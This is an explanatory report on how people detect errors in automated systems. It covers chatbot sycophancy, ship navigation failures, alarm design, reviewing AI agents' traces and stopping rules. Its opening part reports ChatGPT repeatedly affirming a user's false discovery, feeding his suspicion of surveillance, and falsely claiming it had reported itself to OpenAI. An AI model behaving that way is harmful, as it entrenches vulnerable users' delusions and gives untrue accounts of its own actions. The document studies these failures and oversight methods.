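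Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT began on 6 May, when he asked about pi after watching a video about it with his youngest son. He suggested that numbers might change over time. Within 36 messages, the chatbot was telling him that some of the most advanced thinkers in physics were only beginning to have such ideas. He had not finished high school and could not judge the mathematics, but he had doubts from the first night.

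| When | Brooks's doubt | The response |
|---|---|---|
| First conversation, from 6 May | He asks ChatGPT whether he sounds crazy or delusional | "Not even remotely crazy", and a suggestion that he write a manifesto |
| The same conversation | He says that he didn't graduate from high school | ChatGPT points out that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either |
| 13 May | He asks whether ChatGPT is stuck in a role-play and the theory exists only in their conversation | ChatGPT denies it and says that he has found something real |
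| Around 17 May | He asks a second chatbot, Google's Gemini, about the theory | Gemini says that he would be a modern Einstein if the theory were viable |
| Soon afterwards | He says that he needs human help and has lost his mind | ChatGPT compliments him |
| Later in May | His brother thinks that he is manic and has delusions of grandeur | ChatGPT explains why he is not, and offers to help him write a simpler version for his brother |
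| 24 May | He asks Gemini again, in a new chat and in neutral terms | Gemini puts the chance that the discovery is real at "approaching 0%" |

Brooks kept looking for evidence, so he was not simply complacent, but he looked mostly to ChatGPT, the source he doubted. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues say in a summary of the case for a psychiatry podcast that ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times that the discovery was real, a figure that appears to come from press reports.

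Repeated reassurance from a chatbot can feel like strong evidence even when it is weak. Suppose a chatbot endorses 90% of good ideas and 80% of bad ones. An endorsement then multiplies the odds that an idea is good by 0.9/0.8, which is only 1.125. A user who treated fifty endorsements as independent would multiply the odds by about 360. But the endorsements aren't independent, because the chatbot's input includes its earlier answers and it tends to stay consistent with them, so endorsements after the first may add almost no evidence.

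These percentages are invented, but ChatGPT did agree with Brooks most of the time. Futurism reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran some of the company's own software for detecting such behaviour on a conversation of more than 200 messages. The software flagged "unwavering agreement" in more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages. Some of that agreement may have been harmless, since the software didn't count mathematical errors.

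ChatGPT also explained away evidence from other people. On 15 May, Brooks followed its suggestions and contacted the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and other institutions to warn them that his mathematics could break modern encryption. Almost nobody replied. ChatGPT told him that a security agency was probably watching him, although the obvious explanation was that the experts didn't take him seriously. He began to look for a black van outside his home. When his brother told him to snap out of it, ChatGPT sympathised and told Brooks that not everyone was ready for his ideas.

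His other checks were not much better. The four friends who saw his screenshots were enthusiastic, but they may not have known enough mathematics to find the error. When he first consulted Gemini, he asked leading questions, and its answer depended on the theory being viable, which was what he needed to find out. His questions also included ChatGPT's claims, so Gemini was not a fully independent check.

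On 24 May, Brooks described his discovery to Gemini as a hypothetical case and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini replied that the other AI had probably not understood the problem and was reflecting its user's excitement. Brooks showed this reply to ChatGPT, which defended the theory, and he then spent about half an hour passing messages between the two chatbots. By the end, he was convinced the theory was false.

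Gemini probably didn't change Brooks's mind alone. By then he had contacted dozens of junior researchers about a supposed message from aliens, and their silence bothered him more than the security experts' silence had. Michigan Public (2026) likewise reports that he began to doubt the discovery when nobody responded, and stopped believing in it after Gemini told him it was impossible. If Gemini had given him the same answer a week earlier, he might have dismissed it as he had dismissed his brother.

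ChatGPT admitted that the theory was false only after Brooks had realised it was. It congratulated him for challenging it and apologised at length, so it was still agreeing with him. It also claimed to have reported itself to people at OpenAI, which it couldn't do. A chatbot's confession isn't reliable evidence of what went wrong, even when its main admission is true.

Brooks took 18 days to detect the error, although he had suspected it on the first night. The case strongly suggests that reassurance prolonged the delay, since he asked directly whether the theory was real and ChatGPT could have answered honestly at any time. But this is only one case, and nobody knows what Brooks would have done if ChatGPT had disagreed with him. He is now suing OpenAI, which gives him a reason to emphasize the chatbot's role, although Milton's account draws on messages from the time.

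Cases this extreme are uncommon. According to a Santa Clara University page, OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. The estimate doesn't show how many of them became ill because of a chatbot.

### Whether newer models still reinforce mistaken beliefs

Brooks used GPT-4o, and OpenAI has since released less flattering models. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on real chatbot conversations from 18 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The researchers gave each model part of a conversation, up to one of the user's messages, and had it write the next reply. Each test used the original conversation, so a model's replies never affected what the user said later. Another AI model judged whether each reply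 showed any of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion.

| Source of the replies | Replies that showed delusional behaviour |
|---|---|
| The chatbots in the original conversations | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.2% |

These rates are far higher than we would expect in ordinary use, because the researchers chose conversations in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. That choice also explains much of the gap between the original replies, most of which GPT-4o wrote, and GPT-4o's new ones. The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 is fairer, because both responded to the same conversations, and it shows a large improvement. However, the AI judge's decisions matched human annotators' only 78% of the time, so small differences between models may mean little.

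Luke Nicholls, who led another 2026 study comparing chatbots, told Futurism that reinforcing delusions is a preventable failure, not inherent to the technology. The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 supports this. But newer or larger models were not always better. For example, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse than the older GPT-4-turbo, which showed delusional behaviour in 32.3% of replies.

Longer conversations were also riskier. With GPT-5.4, adding 100 earlier messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points. A chatbot that answers a fresh question sensibly may therefore give a worse answer after days of conversation, when a user like Brooks most needs a correction. The test measures whether a model can break out of a conversation that has already gone wrong, not how likely it is to start one. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.4.

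More recently, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, for *sycophancy*, in which a chatbot goes along with a user's false claims or flatters them without good reason. The tests covered both everyday and dangerous matters. In one example, a manager insists without evidence that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose.

A third AI model played the user in 500 such scenarios. It sent five messages in each, adapting them to the chatbot's replies, and often pressed its point without new evidence. A good chatbot should keep its position when the user has no new evidence, but change it if the user produces, for example, a message in which the colleague admits to the delay. A chatbot that never changed its mind would look resistant to pressure but leave its own errors uncorrected.

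The models still tended to give way under sustained pressure. An instruction to put accuracy first made them less sycophantic but also colder, and they sometimes ignored the feelings a user had described. A user in distress might stop listening to such a chatbot, even when it is right.

Pulipaka and colleagues made the scenarios harder than ordinary conversations. They wrote two versions of each scenario, and if only one version made a separate model fail, they kept that one. The results therefore show that current models can still reinforce mistaken beliefs, but not how often they do so in normal use.

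Of the failures the AI judge cited, 94% came after the chatbot's first reply. Each conversation had five chatbot replies, so an even spread would have put 80% of the failures after the first. The effect of repeated pressure is therefore smaller than the 94% suggests, but a test that stopped after one reply would still have missed most of the failures.

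## Displays and warnings that make an error visible sooner

The *Royal Majesty* carried a Loran-C receiver that could have revealed the error in the ship's displayed position, but only if an officer thought to check it. Designers can make error detection depend less on people's vigilance, but a change that helps with one step of detection may not help with another. For example, a louder alarm is useless if the equipment hasn't detected a fault, and a clear display can still show the wrong position.

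### Labelling where a position comes from

Nothing changed on the *Royal Majesty*'s main console when the GPS receiver lost the satellite signals. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' association, stressed that a console that uses several sources of position data should clearly show which one is in use.

Part of the problem was that the format ships' instruments used to exchange data had no code for a receiver that had switched to dead reckoning, so Raytheon's receiver kept identifying itself as GPS. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1997), the NTSB asked the National Marine Electronics Association, which maintains the format, for an explicit way to mark dead-reckoning positions.

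Version 2.3 of the format added a field in which the letter E marks an estimated, or dead-reckoned, position, according to the documentation of GPSD, a program that reads GPS receivers. The documentation links the field to the needs of the US Federal Aviation Administration, so the NTSB's letter may not have been the reason for it. According to a receiver manual on ManualsOnline, the receiver must also mark estimated positions as invalid.

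This makes a misunderstanding between manufacturers less likely, but a code in the data helps the crew only if the next device reads it and displays the result. Raytheon's receiver already marked its positions as invalid in 1995, but the autopilot ignored the mark. After the accident, the autopilot's maker adopted a newer version of the format and took steps to exclude receivers capable of dead reckoning from its systems.

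A label is simple to add, but it is easy to overlook because it rarely gets in anyone's way. The NTSB therefore recommended that critical alarms sound continuously until someone silences them. It concluded that such an alarm on the GPS receiver would have alerted the officers shortly after they left Bermuda, cutting the delay from more than 33 hours to perhaps a few minutes.

### Comparing sources and watching the gap grow

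When a receiver gives false positions but indicates normal operation, as the one on the *Rosco Poplar* did, detecting the error requires a second source because a label can't reveal it. The NTSB recommended that bridge systems compare positions from several independent receivers and alert the crew to any significant discrepancy. It thought the *Royal Majesty* might not have run aground if its autopilot had compared GPS with Loran-C.

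On the *Rosco Poplar*, comparing the displayed position with that from one of the ship's other two GPS units could have warned the pilot about 40 minutes before he ordered the turn, provided that the other unit was working. The displayed position was 1,000 metres wrong at 02:52 and 1,704 metres wrong at 03:11, so the error was growing by about 37 metres a minute. At that rate, it would have passed 200 metres, the limit on the *Royal Majesty*'s alarm, at about 02:30.

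A fixed limit is harder to choose when the sources normally disagree a little. GPS and Loran-C on the *Royal Majesty* agreed only to within about a mile when both were working, so the limit might need to be three miles to avoid false alarms. At a drift of half a knot, the gap would take about six hours to reach three miles.

A graph of the hourly differences could reveal the drift sooner. If the differences varied at random, five consecutive readings would be in rising order only once in 120 times. A graph would also show how fast the problem was getting worse, which a single alarm does not. But this argument rests only on arithmetic, and the NTSB asked for alerts about discrepancies, not graphs.

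Comparing receivers also has limits. Two that disagree don't show which one is wrong, and three GPS units can all fail together if something blocks the satellite signals. The NTSB also wanted manufacturers to carry out a *failure modes and effects analysis*, a routine practice in aerospace engineering that lists the ways each part of a system can fail and traces the consequences. On the *Royal Majesty*, it would probably have shown that one loose cable could both cause an error in the receiver and keep the alarm meant to check it from detecting that error.

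International standards have changed since then. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted *Revised Performance Standards for Integrated Navigation Systems* (2007) and later amended them for equipment installed from July 2020. These are recommendations to governments about new installations, so an older ship may keep its old equipment. The IMO's *Performance Standards for Multi-System Shipborne Radionavigation Receivers* (2015) cover information about how far a position can be trusted, but let the manufacturer choose the method. InterManager's *IMO Sub Committee on Navigation Communications and Search and Rescue* (2026) reports that an IMO subcommittee was still considering standards in June 2026 for receivers that monitor the integrity of their own positions. In 2022, the *Rosco Poplar* could still sail with three GPS units and a switch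 that used only one at a time.

### Where to set the alarm

Any alarm based on a varying quantity needs a threshold, and a lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false ones. Suppose a monitor compares two receivers 1,000 times, including ten times while one receiver is failing. The gap between their readings averages 300 metres when both are working and 500 metres when one is failing, with a standard deviation of 100 metres in both cases.

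| Alarm sounds above | Failures caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 metres | 8.4 | 157 | 5% |
| 500 metres | 5.0 | 23 | 18% |
| 600 metres | 1.6 | 1 | 54% |

Every threshold here involves a trade-off. The crew would soon learn to ignore an alarm set at 400 metres, and one set at 600 metres would miss most failures.

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon reviewed experiments on such alerts in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007) and concluded that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time tends to leave people worse off than having no aid. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley similarly found that aids that were 85% or 96% reliable helped people detect a signal, but one that was 60% reliable did not.

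Reliability in this sense is a poor measure of an alarm when failures are rare. The 600-metre alarm gives the right result in 99% of comparisons, but an alarm that never sounded would too. Designers also need to know how many failures an alarm misses and how serious each miss is.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* argues for accepting more false alarms, because systems that tend to miss events appear to harm performance. In its experiment, an alert with four false alarms for every miss improved people's accuracy and their performance on a second task. The 500-metre alarm in the table comes close to that ratio, but four out of five of its alarms are false, so the ratio is tolerable only if people can check each alarm quickly.

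*Graded alarms*, also called likelihood alarms, show how strong the evidence is. The monitor could display a quiet caution above 400 metres and sound an alarm above 600. About 4% of cautions and 54% of alarms would then be real, so the crew could glance at another instrument after a caution and stop other work after an alarm. A single threshold discards this information about the strength of the evidence. But the same paper says that the benefits of likelihood alarms need more research, and people may learn to ignore the cautions.

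### Removing the display a person is staring at

People absorbed in one task can miss an alarm in plain view, a problem psychologists call *attentional tunnelling*. More alarms may not help them. The aviation researcher Frédéric Dehais and his colleagues instead tried briefly removing the information that held the person's attention and showing the message they needed in its place.

Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron tested such warnings in *GHOST*, using pilots in a flight simulator in December 2002. The pilots set out from Toulouse-Blagnac to land at Francazal. Bad visibility made landing there dangerous, so the right decision was to fly back to Blagnac. For some pilots, an experimenter blanked the instrument they were using to find Francazal and showed short warnings in its place. The central display then showed a message that visibility was low and that they should fly back.

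| | Flew back | Landed by luck | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 pilots without the intervention | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 12 pilots with the intervention | 9 | 1 | 2 |

A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.003). One of the pilots who crashed had circled Francazal five times and said afterwards that he had noticed none of the messages. The other two who stayed said they had carried on to test the simulator.

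The wording mattered too. Pilots ignored an early message, "Don't land", thinking it was a simulator fault. They responded at once to "Fly back to Blagnac", which gave them something to do instead.

The experiment can't show whether blanking the instrument was necessary, because no group received the same instructions with the instrument still visible. The pilots who flew back may have needed only a clear suggestion, and some said the messages resembled what a human co-pilot would have proposed.

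*Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation* (Dehais, Causse and Tremblay, 2011) provides better evidence about attention. In the experiment, 23 people steered a ground robot by video and tried to read the writing on both sides of a target. During the task, the robot's battery ran low and the robot began returning to base by itself. The battery icon turned orange, the displayed mission stage changed and the word "Supervised" flashed twice. All the participants had learned in training what these signs meant and that they should let the robot return.

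Eight of the 12 people in the control group kept trying to read the target and later said they had noticed none of the signs. For the other 11 participants, the video disappeared for one second, an explanation replaced it for three seconds, and the video then returned with the explanation on top for another three. All 11 noticed the problem, and 10 let the robot go. The other thought the battery would last and carried on.

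Eye tracking showed that nine of the 11 looked away from the video area during the blank second, before the explanation appeared. Five of them looked at the battery gauge. So the blank screen seems to have freed their attention, although not everyone understood until they saw the explanation. After the battery warning, the control group spent 91% of the time looking at the video, compared with 60% in the other group.

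This method can be dangerous because it might remove information the person needs at that moment. The researchers stopped the robot while the video was blank, but an aircraft can't be stopped in flight. They recommend the method only as a last resort, in highly hazardous situations where ordinary alerts have failed.

The method also works only if a person or the equipment has already detected the problem, so it can't expose a silent error. In the simulator, the experimenter knew that the landing was dangerous, and the robot's software had registered the low battery. The *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot did not read the mark showing that its position data were invalid, so it could not have triggered such a warning.

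### Sources and contradictions in chatbot answers

A chatbot can display an explanation and sources alongside an answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these help people recognise wrong answers. The 308 participants received difficult factual questions, each with an answer from an invented chatbot called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

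| Theta's answer came with | People who rejected it when wrong | People who rejected it when right | Confidence after a wrong answer (1–7) | Time spent on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 21.8% | 32.8% | 4.92 | 53 seconds |
| An explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | 5.47 | 63 seconds |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 5.43 | 83 seconds |
| Both | 23.1% | 20.1% | 5.61 | 86 seconds |

Explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. When given sources, people rejected more of the wrong answers and fewer of the right ones, but took about 30 seconds longer over a wrong answer. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the improvement on wrong answers.

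Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, which is why participants with no extra help rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the percentages.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who opened none. Careful people may be more likely to open sources, so reading them might not have caused the whole difference. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, which is not true of every chatbot's references.

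Readers can detect some errors without checking another source because the answer contradicts itself. For example, Theta said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People rejected only 30% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 17% of those with consistent ones. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, so those questions may have been easier for other reasons. Software that highlighted contradictions might help more people notice them, but Kim and colleagues suggest testing such features with users first.

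The best display for accuracy may not be the best one for finding errors. If *e* is the share of answers that are wrong, the table gives

accuracy with explanations = 0.782(1 − *e*) + 0.172*e*

accuracy with sources = 0.734(1 − *e*) + 0.318*e*

Explanations alone produce more correct final answers when the chatbot is wrong less than about 25% of the time, because people gain more by accepting right answers than they lose by accepting wrong ones. A company that measured only final accuracy could therefore choose the display that makes errors harder to find. That choice may be fine for trivia, but not where one undetected error does serious harm.

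Chatbots can also show how uncertain they are, but studies that Kim and colleagues review found that only some ways of doing this help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) used hard medical questions to compare displays that marked uncertainty for individual tokens (words or parts of words), for relations, or for the whole output.

| Display | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 65.7% |
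| By token | 64.8% |
| By relation | 64.6% |
| For the whole output | 61.7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the displays had no significant effect on completion time or on what people thought of the system. The researchers suggest that models often underestimate their own uncertainty, which would leave many errors unmarked. The questions may also have been too hard to check. One participant reported searching the web carefully and being very confident in the results, but got only half the answers right.

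### Reading the record of an agent's work

An agent can leave a long *trace*, a record of its steps with comments and often screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied whether better traces help people find errors. They used Magentic-UI, a system whose agent operates a web browser.

In the first study, 12 employees of a technology company used the ordinary trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. The most common cause, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed. The information was in the trace, but many participants found the trace long and repetitive.

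The researchers then tried three shorter summaries with 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study. The summaries were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements that also listed the agent's assumptions, such as that the family would bring no guests.

| Summary | Wrong results recognised | Right results accepted | Average time per task |
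|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Participants did worst at spotting wrong results with the flowchart, and those who accepted an error often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A plan can be sensible even if the agent carries out one step badly. Participants did best with the checklist but took over two minutes longer. Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the differences.

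For the final study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full trace and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged finished tasks with this interface and with the ordinary trace, and half of the tasks had wrong results.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right results rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
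| Average time when participants recognised an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they recognised an error (1–7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The paper reports that overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%. The counts in the table, calculated from the paper's published averages, show that this gain came entirely from people accepting more correct results. They recognised errors about 41 seconds faster but didn't recognise more of them. With so few participants, even the gain in speed is uncertain.

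The rise in confidence is more worrying, because it was largest when people were wrong. With the new interface, people were more confident after missing an error than after finding one, so a manager could not have relied on their stated confidence to judge whether they were right.

One likely reason is that the checklist repeated the agent's mistakes. The researchers prepared it by hand from the trace, so a requirement wrongly recorded there as met got a green tick. The tick made the claim easier to find but was not evidence that it was true. Participants also tended to check the parts they could easily verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Checking the sums can feel thorough even if the agent used the wrong prices.

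Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish *perceived oversight*, how well people think they have checked, from *behavioural oversight*, what they do to check, and *effective oversight*, whether they find and fix the error. An interface can make people feel more thorough, and even lead them to open more screenshots, without drawing their attention to the one that matters. To improve detection, an interface has to add evidence that differs between right and wrong results, or direct people to evidence they would otherwise have missed.

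Participants in the second study liked seeing the agent's assumptions, and some found errors that way. They also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find, which a list of completed steps tends to leave out. In the aquarium task, a line such as "child's price not found, estimated" would have given users a direct cue.

Studies that measure only how fast people find information can make an interface look better than it is at exposing errors. In *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), eight people answered questions about what agents had done, such as how long the agents had spent on each activity. With a new interface, people took 90 seconds per question instead of 145, and got 93% right instead of 80%. But they knew from the questions what to look for, whereas someone looking for an unknown error has to work that out.

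AgentGUI can also have a second AI model audit the agent's files against the task's requirements and send the agent back to work if something is missing. In a test where small models had to produce 15 files from a patient's records, one audit raised the completion rate from 44% to 78% for one model and from 92% to 98% for a larger one. The scoring covered only whether the files existed, not whether their contents were correct. An automatic check may reveal missing work sooner than a better display would, because nobody has to read the trace.

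### Watching an agent while it works

In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study, participants reviewed the agent's work only after it had finished. Saving 41 seconds at that point shortens the review but doesn't help a user stop a harmful action an hour earlier. To do that, the user needs to see the problem while the agent is still running.

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites using four strategies. The agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but these strategies didn't equally improve people's ability to step in once a problematic action was visible. Participants' comments suggested that whether they stepped in depended partly on recognising that a risky moment called for their judgement. A stop button is little use if the person supervising doesn't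 realise that an ordinary-looking click is a serious mistake.

Showing more of the agent's reasoning may not solve this. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It* (2026) found it useful only when they could keep up with it and understand it. One said that following an agent too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". Interviews with 17 developers, reviewed in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), likewise describe people spot-checking agents' work instead of reading all of it. A live display for such users would have to pick out the few steps that need a decision, and users could still miss an error that the software didn't flag as risky.

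## Checkpoints and stopping rules set in advance

Even with a better display, the user has to decide when to look at it and what to do about a bad sign. They can make both decisions in advance by setting checkpoints for when to look and stopping rules for how to respond.

Setting the rule before the trip matters because people reason differently once they are committed. A driver who picks a turn-back time at home has not yet lost an hour they want to recover or taken a route they want to defend. A rule is also easier to apply than a judgement about whether the planner is wrong, because anyone can see whether two road numbers match, even when tired or busy. And with a limit such as two mismatches in the first four landmarks, a driver counts together signs they would otherwise explain away separately.

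### Six ways to get people to stop

In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared six techniques for getting people to put less money into a failing course of action. *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, by Pala, Vriens and Vennix, summarises the techniques and results.

| Technique | Effect on further investment after bad results |
|---|---|
| Set minimum targets that, if missed, will lead to a change of policy | Reduced it |
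| Ease people's worries about justifying their first decision | Reduced it |
| Tell people that others will judge how well they made the decision | Reduced it |
| Tell people that others will judge how their first investment turned out | Increased it |
| List the advantages and disadvantages of each option | Did not reduce it |
| Tell people that their decisions are a reliable sign of their ability | Did not reduce it |

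Listing pros and cons lets a committed person fill the page with reasons to continue, even though it seems like the most careful method. Setting a minimum target means deciding in advance which number matters and when it is too low. The other two successful techniques make stopping less embarrassing. Stopping a failing project confirms that it failed, but a manager can still look competent if the boss judges the quality of the decision rather than the result.

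The evidence for judging the process has since weakened. In 2021, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tried to reproduce the two effects of accountability from the 1992 paper *Deescalation strategies*, first with materials as close to the original as possible and then with a stronger version. FORRT's page on the paper records the attempt as a failure. The attempt did not test minimum targets.

Stopping rules may work better when someone else sets them. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) tested five decision aids on senior executives whose new product was failing. Rules that the executives set for themselves at the launch did little to reduce their bias toward continuing, and so did better information. A rule fixed for them in advance worked much better, and bringing in a new person to make the decision worked slightly better still. No method removed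 the bias completely. Executives who write their own rule may choose a lenient one, or feel free to change it later.

Pala and colleagues object that a fixed stopping condition makes it harder to work out what has gone wrong. In their experiment, 116 students who had backed a supermarket's strategy learned that it was doing badly and decided how much of €1 million to invest in it. Students with no help invested an average of €624,000, those with a list of important factors €489,000, and those with a diagram of how the factors affected each other €433,000. Only the diagram's effect was clearly significant, and the two aids did not differ reliably. So information can help if it directs people to the right questions. But people can also stop first and diagnose the problem once it is no longer getting worse.

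### Why crews land when the rule says go around

For decades, airlines have had stopping rules for landings. An approach is *stabilised* when the aircraft is on the right path at the right speed, with its wheels and flaps set for landing and its engines at suitable power. The crew check this at a *gate*, a fixed height above the airport, typically 1,000 feet in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. If the approach isn't stabilised, they must break off the landing and climb away.

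The rule that flight crews should go around when an approach is unstable fails as a stopping rule because crews almost never follow it. According to Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, up to 4% of approaches are unstable and crews go around in only about 3% of those. AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) gives a similar figure of 3% to 5%.

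To find out why, the researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots. If a pilot had both gone around and landed from an unstable approach in the previous five years, the researchers picked at random which event the pilot would describe.

| Average rating from 1 to 6 | Pilots describing a go-around | Pilots describing an unstable landing |
|---|---|---|
| The approach seemed risky or unmanageable | 4.20 | 2.36 |
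| Agreement with the company's policy | 4.29 | 4.24 |
| "We should not have made that decision" | 1.43 | 4.15 |

Both groups agreed with the policy about equally, and many of the pilots who landed regretted it. Unlike the other group, the pilots who landed hadn't thought the approach was dangerous. They apparently relied on their own judgement of the risk, which the rule was meant to replace. However, a pilot who landed safely may remember the approach as less risky than it seemed at the time, and choosing the event at random doesn't remove that distortion.

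Pilots also had reasons to doubt that the rule was serious. Those who landed instead of going around tended to think their company's criteria were unrealistic, and fewer than half expected a reprimand. Many airlines' monitoring programmes flagged an approach only if it broke more than one criterion, although the policy usually required a go-around for breaking one. Managers often didn't know how bad the problem was. In a separate survey of 128 managers, 34 estimated how often crews across the industry followed the rule, and their average estimate was 20%.

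Colleagues seldom reminded the pilots of it either. Of the pilots who went around, 56% recalled someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who landed. A couple of airlines told the researchers that their crews followed the rule nearly every time, so low compliance may be avoidable.

A stricter rule isn't automatically safer, because going around has its own dangers. Crews reported that about one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. Blajev and Curtis therefore proposed that crews set the aircraft up for landing by 1,000 feet and be fully stable by 500, but have to go around only if they are still unstable at 300. They chose 300 feet by working out the last safe turning point for a bad case, an aircraft descending at 1,500 feet a minute with its engines idling. US rules allow eight seconds for the engines to deliver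 enough power to climb:

height lost = 1,500 ÷ 60 × 8 = 200 feet

This leaves 100 feet to spare. The gate comes later than the old ones, but pilots may be more willing to obey a limit if they understand its purpose.

The UK regulator is more wary of late gates. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026) reports that landings from unstable approaches have become more common, and warns that a lower gate in clear weather may just produce more rushed approaches. It says that continuing while unstable makes an adverse event, such as a hard landing, 80 to 100 times more likely. Bad weather may explain some of that difference, since it can cause both unstable approaches and adverse events. Captains may still continue, but only if they can name a specific hazard that would make going around more dangerous. Being behind schedule or uneasy about going around doesn't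 count.

That is a sensible way to allow exceptions. Blajev and Curtis suggest another, which is to agree on them before the descent. For example, if an airline requires the wheels to touch down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway, its policy could let the crew agree beforehand on ten seconds for a long, dry runway. The crew could not extend the limit during the descent.

What pilots are required to say also matters. If a pilot has to speak only when something is wrong, silence may mean that all is well, that the pilot hasn't noticed a problem, or that a junior pilot is afraid to speak. Blajev and Curtis prefer calls that a pilot must make on every approach, so that a missing call is itself a cue. In AIN's example, one pilot says "500 feet, unstable" and the other replies "go-around", with no need for discussion. Blajev and Curtis think automatic alerts could help even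 more, because they don't depend on anyone's opinion or courage.

### How far apart to put checkpoints

The earlier calculation of how often to check an agent assumed that every check reveals an error if there is one. Most real checks miss some. Suppose a user checks every *T* hours and each check catches an existing error with probability *d*. An error begins, on average, halfway between two checks, so the next check comes *T*/2 hours later. Catching the error takes 1/*d* checks on average, and each check after the first adds another *T* hours:

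average delay = *T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1) = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2)

Let *k* be the minutes each check takes, λ the number of errors per hour, and *r* the minutes of work lost for each hour that an error goes undetected. Then

minutes lost per hour = *k*/*T* + λ*rT*(1/*d* − 1/2)

The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives

*T* = √(*k* / (λ*r*(1/*d* − 1/2)))

The table uses a two-minute check, one error per 100 hours, and an hour of lost work for each hour of delay (*k* = 2, λ = 0.01, *r* = 60).

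| Chance that a check catches the error | Best interval | Average delay | Minutes lost per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.6 hours | 1.3 hours | 155 |
| 70% | 1.9 hours | 1.8 hours | 211 |
| 40% | 1.3 hours | 2.6 hours | 310 |

The bottom row is realistic for some work, since the programmers testing an agent's code fixed 39% of its silent defects. A user with such a weak check should look twice as often as one with a perfect check, and will still find errors twice as late. Improving the check is often better than using it more. Here, a check that never missed an error would be worth doing if it took up to eight minutes, four times as long as the weak one takes.

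The formula also holds only if each check has an independent chance of finding the error, so someone who checks repeatedly should vary what they look at.

Like the earlier calculation, this one applies only to harm that builds up steadily. Whatever the regular interval, a check must come before every step that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file, sending a message or making a payment. Such a check saves, on average,

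chance that the step is wrong × *d* × harm if it goes ahead

If one deletion in 500 is wrong and would lose 50 hours of work, even the check that catches 40% of wrong deletions would save an average of 2.4 minutes per deletion, which is more than the two minutes it takes.

### Pauses and approval prompts

A designer can build a checkpoint into software with a *cognitive forcing function*, which makes people wait or think before they see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of these with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion only if they clicked a button, some had to make their own choice first, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it.

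When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately chose the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. With the forcing functions, they followed the AI 48% of the time and were right 27% of the time. People with no AI still did better, answering 49% of the same questions correctly. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the study can't show whether waiting works better than choosing first.

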